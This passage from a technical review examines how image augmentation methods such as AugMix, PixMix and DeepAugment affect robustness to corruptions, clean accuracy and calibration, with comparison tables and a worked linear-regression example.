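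The augmentation does not affect Div, so the bound cannot explain why a method helps with noise but not with blur. The guaranteed flat region is also small. Yoo and Yoon measured $\sigma^{x}_{\min} = 0.20$ and $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max} = 52.56$ on CIFAR-100, so filling a ball of radius 1 around each image guarantees a flat region of radius about 0.004.

The proofs also depend on the strong assumptions that the network is approximately linear around its current weights and inputs and that it can fit the augmented data perfectly. The flatness result compares the sharpest solutions that fit the training data perfectly, with and without augmentation, but training may not find these solutions.

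The assumption that augmented images fill a ball is especially doubtful. AugMix draws at most 12 continuous random numbers per image (nine severities, two independent chain weights and the final blending weight), while a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. AugMix's outputs can therefore lie close to the original image but cannot fill the space around it. Yoo and Yoon's check measures only how far the augmented images are from the original, not whether they cover all directions.

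The experiments compare five methods, including RandAugment, which applies random operations of a chosen strength, and StyleAug, which applies random style transfer. "Nearby images" is the share of augmented CIFAR-100 images within a distance of 0.5 from the original. "Sharpness" is the average CIFAR-100 loss after adding random noise to the weights, so lower values mean a flatter minimum.

| Training | Nearby images | Sharpness | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet-C error |
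|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 2.37 | 59.1% | 69.4% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 1.87 | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 1.67 | 46.6% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 1.40 | 35.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 2.38 | 62.3% | 56.7% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 3.39 | 70.9% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the three methods with flatter minima than standard training are also the three that improved robustness. DeepAugment provides further support, since on CIFAR it produced almost no nearby images and did not help, while on ImageNet it produced as many as AugMix and helped the most. But it greatly reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR images, so it may have failed there simply because its distortions are too strong for such small images.

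Among the methods that improved robustness on CIFAR-100, the number of nearby images poorly predicts how much each method helped. AugMix produced about 80 times as many as PixMix but improved robustness less. On ImageNet, AugMix produced as many as DeepAugment but barely improved robustness. This ImageNet result comes from a single run and is unusually weak compared with other studies, perhaps because Yoo and Yoon trained a small ResNet-18 for only 50 epochs.

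Measures of flatness also give conflicting results. DeepAugment had by far the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100 by one measure, but a sharper one than standard training by another.

Two further results count against the theory. Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug lowered CIFAR-100-C error to 53.5%, well below either method alone and below standard training. Yoo and Yoon had predicted that the combination would help little, since both methods leave the area around the original empty. StyleAug also gave the highest accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, at 83.7% compared with 79.8% for standard training and 79.5% for PixMix. Similarity explains this more easily, because style transfer makes photographs look more like paintings.

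(The paper also reports large gains for AugMix and PixMix on CIFAR's dissimilar corruptions. Those error rates are lower than the same models' error rates on clean test images, which suggests a mistake in the test.)

### Robust pathways inside the network

Yang and colleagues looked for the source of robustness in individual parts of a network. They define a pathway as the computation that leads from the image to one feature in a given layer. To measure its sensitivity to a corruption, they divide the change in the feature by the change in the image:

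$$D = \frac{\|z - \hat{z}\|}{\|x - \hat{x}\|}$$

Here $z$ and $\hat{z}$ are the feature's values for the clean image $x$ and the corrupted image $\hat{x}$. A pathway is robust if $D$ is small on average.

In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell steadily from early to later layers, for both noise and fog. The researchers then ranked the pathways in the first stage by robustness, switched off either the more or the less robust half, and trained a new final layer on clean images. Networks that kept the more robust half lost less accuracy on corrupted images. Their loss also changed more smoothly with the input. This fits the general idea that smoothness helps, although Yoo and Yoon's theory concerns flatness with respect to the weights.

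Yang and colleagues developed a training method called Suppress and Diversify. Early in training, it keeps the half of the first-stage filters whose features change least between clean and corrupted images. It replaces the other half with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the filters it kept. Ordinary training then continues.

Adding this method to AugMix lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8% to 75.4%. Without AugMix, the method improved a ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. So features that are stable under familiar corruptions may not be stable under others. One possible reason is that the method chooses filters by their response to particular altered images, so it may favor filters suited to those alterations.

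### ImageNet-D: objects in generated scenes

All these explanations concern changes to the pixels of an existing photograph. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to create new pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. The prompts were short phrases such as "a backpack in the wheat field", drawn from 113 kinds of object, 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

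The web-trained model CLIP classified about 94 to 96% of these pictures correctly. To make the test hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 all misclassified. Human annotators then removed unclear or wrongly labelled pictures. Of the 4,835 that remained, more than three quarters had unusual backgrounds.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-D, accuracy |
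|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 78.5% | 8.8% |
| AugMix | 74.7% | 8.8% |
| DeepAugment | 70.3% | 9.4% |

Every augmentation in the table improved robustness on ImageNet-C, but none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D. With this many pictures, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so DeepAugment's small loss could be due to chance. AugMix's loss of 1.5 points is less likely to be. The selection of pictures probably did not favor the standard model, because one of the four models used to find failures was a standard ResNet-50.

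Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected failures, so scores near 10% do not show how the methods would perform on generated scenes in general. But the result fits DeepAugment's lack of success with foreign storefronts, since distorting a photograph of a backpack at school does not train a network to ignore the classroom.

Training on more relevant images did help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet together with generated pictures that the four models had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Extra training on ordinary ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. Part of the improvement carried over to ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in varied settings. Accuracy there rose from 21.5% to 26.1% with the generated pictures and to 24.8% with the extra ImageNet training.

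### LAION-C and models trained on web images

ImageNet-C is a less reliable test for models trained on billions of web images, which may do well on it because they saw similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such web collections already contain noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths. They applied these to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. To check that the distortions could be overcome, they fine-tuned a large Vision Transformer on the distorted images. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

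| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces tiles with small pictures of similar color | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image in bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | shifts strips of the image and its color channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
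| Geometric shapes | covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images still contained enough information for much better performance, so the low initial scores reflect the model's limits. As with ImageNet-C, the researchers ask others not to train on the test distortions.

The LAION-C paper gives two main measurements to show that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Models do worse on it, but this is weak evidence, since the researchers set the highest corruption strength so that either people or a Vision Transformer would do no better than guessing. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two sets of images, is better evidence. Measured from LAION-400M, a large web dataset, it was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

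But familiarity may not explain all of the robustness of web-trained models. Mintun and colleagues tested a network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and its error was almost the same on ImageNet-C-bar (39.2%) as on ImageNet-C (38.1%). On LAION-C, the best models matched the best of 19 human participants overall on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The models clearly beat the humans on the other three distortions.

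## Effects on clean accuracy

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix each made a ResNet-50 slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, according to their own papers. In later tests, AugMix usually raised clean accuracy too, but PixMix sometimes lowered it and DeepAugment lowered it more often than not. Training on stylized images lowered clean accuracy in every comparison. The ImageNet gains are hard to interpret because the augmented networks may have trained for longer than their baselines.

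### How often each method helped

The table below collects 16 comparisons with standard training. Ten come from the papers that introduced the methods, two from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for anomaly detection, and four from Yoo and Yoon's study of flat minima. The last four columns give the method's accuracy minus that of standard training, in percentage points.

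| Results from | Dataset | Network | Baseline error | AugMix | DeepAugment | PixMix | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix paper | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | +1.5 | – | – | −3.3 |
| AugMix paper | CIFAR-10 | AllConvNet | 6.1% | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| AugMix paper | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.8% | +0.9 | – | – | – |
| AugMix paper | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 5.2% | +0.3 | – | – | – |
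| AugMix paper | CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 4.3% | +0.1 | – | – | – |
| DeepAugment paper | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | +1.4 | +0.6 | – | −1.5 |
| DeepAugment paper | Storefronts | ResNet-50 | 27.2% | +0.6 | −3.3 | – | −2.7 |
| PixMix paper | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | +1.1 | – | +1.3 | −1.5 |
| PixMix paper | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 4.4% | +0.1 | – | +0.2 | – |
| PixMix paper | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 21.3% | +0.7 | – | +1.0 | – |
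| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.8% | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 | −1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 13.6% | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Yoo and Yoon | ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 30.5% | −0.2 | −4.4 | −2.6 | – |
| Yoo and Yoon | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 35.3% | +0.3 | +4.8 | +2.2 | – |
| Yoo and Yoon | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 9.8% | +5.4 | −9.3 | +5.5 | – |
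| Yoo and Yoon | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 35.2% | +5.6 | −15.6 | +9.9 | – |

AugMix raised clean accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, PixMix in 7 of 9 and DeepAugment in 3 of 8. Stylized images lowered it in all 6. These counts are only a rough guide, because some comparisons probably describe the same trained networks and two have unusually weak baselines. The AugMix results in the PixMix paper also come from training without the consistency loss.

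Many of the differences are small. Each error rate has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the size of the test set alone (50,000 images for ImageNet, 10,000 for CIFAR-10), so a gain of 0.1 points or a loss of 0.4 in a single comparison could be due to chance.

### Results in the methods' own papers

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 22.4%, PixMix lowered it to 22.6% and DeepAugment to 23.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 22.4% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 21.7% for a ResNet-152. AugMix therefore helped about as much as pretraining on ten times as many labelled images, but less than using a network with three times as many layers.

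DeepAugment and AugMix worked well together on corrupted images, but on clean images they raised the ResNet-50's error to 24.2%, 0.3 points above standard training. Each method lowered the error when used alone, and the combination did 1.7 points worse than AugMix, which is too large a difference to be sampling error. On the larger ResNeXt-101, the combination lowered clean error from 20.7% to 20.1%. The larger network may have enough capacity to learn the heavily distorted images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

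The papers report different clean errors for training on stylized images. Hendrycks and colleagues report 27.2% in the AugMix paper, using their own, milder style transfer. The DeepAugment and PixMix papers both give 25.4%. The network in the DeepAugment paper is probably the one that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized and ordinary images together, since the two have the same mCE. Adding AugMix to the milder style transfer reduced the error from 27.2% to 25.2%, which is still worse than standard training.

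Other robustness methods also reduce accuracy. Patch Uniform raised ImageNet error to 24.5%, and speckle noise raised it to 24.2%. Adversarial training raised it much more, to between 37% and 46% depending on the type and strength of the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the mean error of four networks from 5.4% to 17.3%.

AugMix lowered the mean clean error of four networks on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 5.1%. It improved three of them, most of all DenseNet, but raised the error of AllConvNet from 6.1% to 6.5%. Cutout (4.9%), CutMix (5.0%) and AutoAugment (5.0%) had slightly lower mean errors than AugMix but were much less robust to corruptions.

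PixMix lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 21.3% to 20.3%, but the fractals and feature visualizations it mixes in do not seem to be responsible for this gain. Error was even lower when Hendrycks and colleagues mixed photographs only with altered copies of themselves (19.9%) or with random photographs (19.6%). Feature visualizations alone gave the best result on corrupted images, but the clean error of 21.5% was slightly worse than with standard training. The pictures that improved robustness most therefore seem to have slightly reduced clean accuracy.

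The results on ImageNet are similar. Mixing in fractals alone gave an error of 22.0%, visualizations from a single ResNet gave 22.1%, and the full mixing set gave 22.6%.

### Storefronts and fashion photographs

The DeepAugment paper also tested the methods on two datasets outside ImageNet and CIFAR. On ordinary storefront images, DeepAugment raised the error from 27.2% to 30.5%, style transfer to 29.9% and speckle noise to 28.5%. Only AugMix lowered it, to 26.6%.

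The three harmful methods all disturb fine detail, which AugMix mostly preserves. One possible explanation is that fine detail matters more for storefronts than for most ImageNet objects. A bakery and a pharmacy can have the same shape and differ mainly in the lettering on their signs. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The fashion photographs gave the opposite result. Every augmentation improved mean average precision on ordinary test images, which was 77.6 with standard training. AugMix reached 80.4, style transfer 80.2 and DeepAugment 79.7. A ResNet-152 with standard training scored 80.0, so augmentation helped about as much as using a much larger network. The table above omits these results because it reports accuracy.

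Style transfer lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet and storefronts but raised it on clothes, so whether an augmentation improves clean accuracy depends on the task as well as the method.

### Later evaluations

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix improved a ResNet-50's clean ImageNet accuracy by 1.5, 0.6 and 1.3 points, almost exactly as the original papers reported. They used the methods' official trained networks where possible. Their error rates for all three methods, stylized images and the baseline are within about 0.1 points of the published ones, and a slightly smaller test set could account for the remaining differences. So these results confirm the original measurements, but they probably do not show that retraining would give the same gains.

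The test on 200 ImageNet classes is more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method and averaged three training runs. AugMix lowered the error from the baseline's 13.6% to 13.0%. PixMix raised it to 14.2%, DeepAugment to 15.0% and stylized images to 16.6%. The baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points across runs, so even PixMix's loss of 0.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

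Yoo and Yoon found that every augmentation they tested lowered accuracy on the full ImageNet. The losses were 0.15 points for AugMix, 0.63 for RandAugment, 2.62 for PixMix, 4.43 for DeepAugment and 15.13 for StyleAug. Each figure comes from a single ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs, so the small loss for AugMix could be variation between training runs, but the losses for PixMix and DeepAugment are too large to dismiss.

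On CIFAR, by contrast, Yoo and Yoon report unusually large gains in clean accuracy for AugMix and PixMix, mostly because their baseline was weak. Their standard Wide ResNet misclassified 9.8% of CIFAR-10 test images after 200 epochs, whereas the AugMix paper reports 5.2% for the same architecture after 100 epochs.

With augmentation, the error rates were typical, at 4.4% for AugMix and 4.3% for PixMix. The gains would be about 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points against the AugMix paper's baseline, instead of more than 5. One possible cause of the larger gains is that the baseline used to calculate them was trained without the usual crops and flips, but the paper's training details neither confirm this nor rule it out.

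The CIFAR-100 baseline is also weak, with an error of 35.2%. Zhang and colleagues report 22.8% for a standard ResNet-18. That is a different network, but its error is lower than even that of Yoo and Yoon's PixMix model (25.3%).

DeepAugment's error was 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and 50.8% on CIFAR-100. A weak baseline cannot explain DeepAugment's losses on these datasets, because comparison with a weak baseline makes a method look better.

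### Longer training as an explanation for the gains

A network usually becomes more accurate if it trains for longer, up to a point. If an augmented network trains for longer than its baseline, the comparison mixes the effect of the augmentation with the effect of the extra training.

This may have happened in the AugMix paper's ImageNet experiments, where AugMix and AutoAugment trained for 180 epochs and most other methods perhaps for only the usual 90. AugMix and AutoAugment also had the lowest clean errors in the comparison, 22.4% and 22.8%. Random AutoAugment, which uses the same operations as AugMix, had a higher error, 23.6%.

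AugMix's network processes three versions of every image, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in epochs. It processes six times as many images in 180 epochs as a standard network does in 90.

The PixMix paper has a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their pretrained ResNet-50 for another 90 epochs because heavily augmented networks may need longer to converge, but they do not state whether the baseline also received this extra training. The baseline's error of 23.9% suggests that it did not, since this is close to that of the widely used public ResNet-50. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which compares 56 ResNet-50 models, reports an error of 23.8% for the public network with its original training.

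The other results in the PixMix paper point the same way:

| Training | ImageNet clean error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% |
| AutoAugment | 22.4% |
| Cutout | 22.6% |
| PixMix | 22.6% |
| Mixup | 22.7% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 22.8% |
| CutMix | 22.9% |
| EDSR distortions | 23.5% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% |

Networks trained with six very different augmentations, from AutoAugment to CutMix, have clean errors within half a point of each other and at least one point below the baseline. One would expect this if all six had received the same extra training and the baseline had not. The last three networks have exactly the same clean errors as in the earlier DeepAugment paper, so they are probably older networks without the extra training. None of them improves on the baseline by as much as the other six do.

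This evidence is indirect. The six augmentations could also have similar effects of their own, since most are established ways to improve accuracy. Training the baseline for another 90 epochs with only crops and flips would settle the question.

Training length is less of a problem in the CIFAR experiments. In the PixMix paper, all networks trained for 100 epochs, and PixMix still lowered the error by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. In the AugMix paper, each architecture had a fixed number of epochs, and the mean gain was 0.2 points before rounding. The 200-class ImageNet test also used the same number of epochs for each method, and AugMix helped while PixMix did not. With equal training, AugMix usually improves clean accuracy slightly, and the evidence for PixMix is mixed.

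### The same gain from Cutout

In the PixMix paper, Cutout, which only masks a square region of each image, had the same clean ImageNet error as PixMix but made the network hardly any more robust. It lowered mCE by 1.3 points, compared with 12.4 for PixMix, and slightly raised the error on renditions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Cutout had lower clean errors (3.6% and 19.9%) than PixMix (4.2% and 20.3%), but it raised the error on CIFAR-100-C.

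A method with almost no effect on robustness achieved the same clean error as PixMix. A gain of about one point in clean accuracy therefore brings little robustness by itself, and PixMix's better clean accuracy cannot explain most of its improvement on corrupted images. The result also weakens the idea that PixMix became more accurate because it became more robust.

Robustness can also improve with little or no gain in clean accuracy. Training on EDSR's distorted images lowered clean error by 0.4 points and mCE by 12.8. Yoo and Yoon found that DeepAugment reduced clean ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points but had the lowest error on corrupted images. They describe the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness as weak, and found methods that improved either one while worsening the other.

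### Network size, dataset size and baseline strength

In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, which used the same architecture and number of epochs on both datasets, DeepAugment, PixMix and AugMix raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but lowered it on the full ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, DeepAugment gained 4.8 points, PixMix 2.2 and AugMix 0.3. On ImageNet, DeepAugment lost the most and AugMix the least. Methods that alter images more heavily thus helped more on the small dataset and hurt more on the large one. RandAugment fits this pattern less well, since it gained 5.4 points on Tiny ImageNet but lost only 0.6 on ImageNet.

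The effect on clean accuracy probably depends on whether the network tends to overfit or underfit. A network overfits when it memorizes its training images instead of learning features that work on new ones. This happens easily with a small dataset, and varied copies of the images make memorization harder. A network underfits when it lacks the capacity or training time to learn even its training images well. A small ResNet-18 trained for only 50 epochs on 1.28 million photographs is closer to underfitting, and distorted images take up capacity and training time that it could have used for ordinary ones.

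Several other results fit this explanation. The 200-class version of ImageNet has about a fifth of the full dataset's images, which puts it between Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet in size. On this version, Zhang and colleagues found a small gain for AugMix and moderate losses for PixMix and DeepAugment. All augmentations helped on the fashion dataset, which has only 48,000 training images. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix hurt a ResNet-50 but helped the larger ResNeXt-101.

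DeepAugment's large losses on CIFAR do not fit this pattern, because CIFAR is small too. An augmentation must therefore also suit the images. If it removes the information that identifies an object, a larger network or longer training will not recover it.

The strength of the baseline matters on ImageNet too. The usual ResNet-50 baseline is about 76% accurate, but Krumpl and colleagues include newer training recipes that make the same architecture more accurate by combining techniques such as Mixup, CutMix and longer training. The gains in the table are measured against older, simpler training, so they do not show how much AugMix or PixMix would add to a newer recipe. The gains could well be smaller, since the other techniques already reduce overfitting.

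### How correctly labelled images can raise clean error

Augmentation can reduce clean accuracy by causing underfitting or through manifold intrusion, which makes labels wrong. Extra data can also raise clean error even when all the labels are right and the model fits every example perfectly. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features.

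A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the correct output depends on three features through the rule

$$y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + 2x_3$$

The true weights are therefore $w^* = (2, 0, 2)$, and the second feature is irrelevant. The only training example is $x = (0, 0, 1)$, with the output 2. Any weights with $w_3 = 2$ fit it. If the learner minimizes the sum of squared weights among those that fit, it finds $w = (0, 0, 2)$.

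Now add an altered copy of the example, $x' = (1, 1, 0)$. The rule gives it the output 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2, so the original label is still correct. Fitting both examples requires $w_3 = 2$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and the smallest weights that do so are $w = (1, 1, 2)$. The first two features changed together in the altered copy, so the examples do not separate their effects, and the learner splits the weight equally between them.

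If the features are uncorrelated on ordinary test inputs and average zero, the expected squared error is

$$\text{clean error} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} (w_j - w_j^*)^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ measures how much feature $j$ varies. Suppose that the first feature varies little, with a value of 0.1, and the second varies a lot, with a value of 1. The third does not matter here because its weight is already correct.

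| Training data | Learned weights | Squared error on the altered input | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 2² × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Original and altered copy | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 1² × 0.1 + 1² × 1 = 1.1 |

The altered copy makes the model's predictions correct on altered inputs but nearly triples its clean error, because the model gives weight to an irrelevant feature that varies a great deal in ordinary inputs. If both features had a variance of 1, the same copy would reduce the clean error from 4 to 2.

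The smallest weights that fit the data, $w$, are the projection of $w^*$ onto the directions that the training inputs cover. The difference $w^* - w$ therefore lies entirely in directions they do not cover. Extra examples can only reduce the number of uncovered directions, so they never make this difference longer. But they can change its direction, which can raise clean error when some features vary more than others.

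Adding correctly labelled data therefore never lowers clean accuracy in this setting if all features vary equally and are uncorrelated. It also makes no difference once the original training inputs cover every direction, because the learner then finds the true weights with or without augmentation. The loss of accuracy comes from having too little data to tell which features matter.

The theory therefore explains some of the results above poorly. It predicts that harm should shrink as the original dataset grows, but Yoo and Yoon found gains on Tiny ImageNet and losses on the much larger ImageNet. Underfitting explains that pattern better. The theory does show that an augmentation can reduce clean accuracy without damaging the labels, even when the network is large enough.

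Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a possible remedy for the loss of clean accuracy. A standard model first labels many unlabelled images, and a second model then trains on these together with the original and altered images. The second model learns from the extra images which features vary in ordinary data, which keeps it from relying on the wrong ones. For noiseless linear regression, they proved that the method improves robustness without raising clean error. In experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10, combining it with adversarial training improved both robustness and clean accuracy, for rotated images as well as for small adversarial changes to pixels.

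## Effects on calibration

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix improved calibration on clean ImageNet photographs, and the gains from AugMix and PixMix were usually much larger on corrupted images. Some of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes, but most of the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-R does not. Methods that mix labels as well as images improve calibration less reliably. Mixup, CutMix and NoisyMix can make a network much less confident on clean images than its accuracy justifies.

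### Clean images

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured RMS calibration error for the same four CIFAR-10 networks that they tested for robustness.

| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, AugMix | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 5.4% | 2.2% | 21.2% | 5.2% |
| DenseNet | 7.5% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 4.2% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
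| ResNeXt | 3.0% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Mean | 5.7% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

On clean images, AugMix improved the calibration of three networks and made no difference to ResNeXt, which was already the best calibrated. AllConvNet's calibration improved the most even though AugMix slightly raised its clean error, so better clean accuracy cannot explain that gain.

Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, also found that AugMix made little difference to the calibration of a single ResNeXt on clean images. ECE was 1.25% with standard training and 1.15% with AugMix on CIFAR-10, and 6.9% with standard training and 7.4% with AugMix on CIFAR-100. They measured the standard network on validation images and the AugMix network on test images, so these small differences are weak evidence of any effect from AugMix.

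PixMix had a larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues report in the PixMix paper that the method lowered the RMS calibration error of a Wide ResNet from 6.4% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.6% to 7.0% on CIFAR-100. AugMix without its consistency loss reached 5.1% and 12.5%.

For ImageNet, the supplement to Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ResNet-50 models lists each model's accuracy and ECE on clean images.

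| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 3.6% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4% | 1.5% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9% | 2.8% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.7% | 1.9% |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 76.7% | 4.8% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% |
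| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% |

Accuracy and calibration often moved in opposite directions. Longer PixMix training made the network more accurate but less well calibrated. Training on stylized images lowered accuracy and improved calibration, and further training on ordinary images reversed both effects. CutMix had the highest accuracy in the table and the second-worst calibration.

### Corrupted images and renditions

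Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration usually gets much worse when test images differ from the training images. In the first table above, the standard networks' mean calibration error is four times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones. AugMix reduced this error by about half or more for every architecture.

The PixMix paper gives RMS calibration errors for a ResNet-50 on four ImageNet test sets.

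| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6% | 12.0% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Mixup | 5.8% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 44.6% |
| CutMix | 6.2% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 43.5% |
| AutoAugment | 3.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 4.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 4.2% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| EDSR distortions | 4.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
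| PixMix | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 11.0% |

PixMix had the lowest calibration error on all three shifted test sets and tied with AutoAugment on clean images. Its biggest advantage was on ImageNet-C-bar, where some corruptions resemble its overlays. EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two networks, also improved calibration on every test set.

Comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing them across columns. The standard network's calibration error is 12.0% on ImageNet-C and 20.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, even though it misclassifies about 60% of the images in both. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the difference.

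The fractals and feature visualizations matter more for calibration than for accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing photographs only with altered copies of themselves reduced calibration error from 31.2% to 15.5%, and PixMix reduced it to 8.1%. Mixing photographs only with the fractals and visualizations reduced it to 6.0%, but classification error was slightly higher than with PixMix (31.1% against 30.5%).

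AugMix can also make both accuracy and calibration much worse. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with two convolutional layers to recognize 14 types of traffic sign, and tested it on images with added snow or rain. In the heaviest rain, standard training gave 57.9% accuracy and an ECE of just over 30%, while AugMix gave 29.7% accuracy and an ECE of 54.6%. These are averages over five training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

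The researchers left out AugMix's consistency loss, and the network may have been too small to learn from the altered images. The best method in heavy rain trained on variations from a generative network and reached 70.2% accuracy. A version trained on stronger variations reached 62.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%. Both versions had an advantage over AugMix because the generative network had learned to imitate realistic weather effects.

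### How augmentation reduces overconfidence

Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to networks classifying nearly all their training images correctly. Augmentation makes those images harder to classify, so the network continues to make mistakes on them, and confident mistakes incur a high training loss.

For example, suppose that a network in a two-class problem is right on 90% of its altered training images and has the same confidence $c$ in every prediction. Its average loss is

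$$-0.9 \ln c - 0.1 \ln (1-c)$$

The loss is lowest when the network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the network is right on 90% of its training images, the loss is 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.47 at 99%. If it were right on all of them, the loss would keep falling as confidence approached 100%.

Augmentation can improve calibration without softening the labels, but it does not guarantee good calibration on test images, which may be easier or harder than the altered training images.

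AugMix's consistency loss probably adds to the effect. If a network assigns 99% confidence to its prediction for a photograph but only 70% for an altered copy, training can reduce the loss by raising the second figure or lowering the first. This makes large differences in confidence between similar images less likely.

However, AugMix's altered images seem to provide most of the calibration benefit even without the consistency loss. In the PixMix paper, AugMix without this loss reduced the calibration error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C from 22.7% to 9.4%. The AugMix paper, which used the loss, reported a reduction from 27.6% to 8.7% for a narrower Wide ResNet.

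### Mixed and softened labels

Mixup labels a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", so full confidence in either class is wrong for that image. Label smoothing has a similar effect because it moves a fixed part of every label's weight from the correct class to the others. Both methods discourage high confidence, which can correct an overconfident network or make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

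In the AugMix paper, Mixup raised the calibration error, averaged over the four CIFAR-10 networks, from 5.7% to 13.9% on clean images but lowered it from 23.0% to 11.4% on corrupted ones. A network that is underconfident on clean images can be better calibrated on corrupted images, where its accuracy is lower.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in more recent methods. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured its ECE with and without a correction.

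| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Mixup | 95.6% | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Mixup, corrected | 96.0% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| NoisyMix | 95.6% | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| NoisyMix, corrected | 95.7% | 8.5% | 7.8% |

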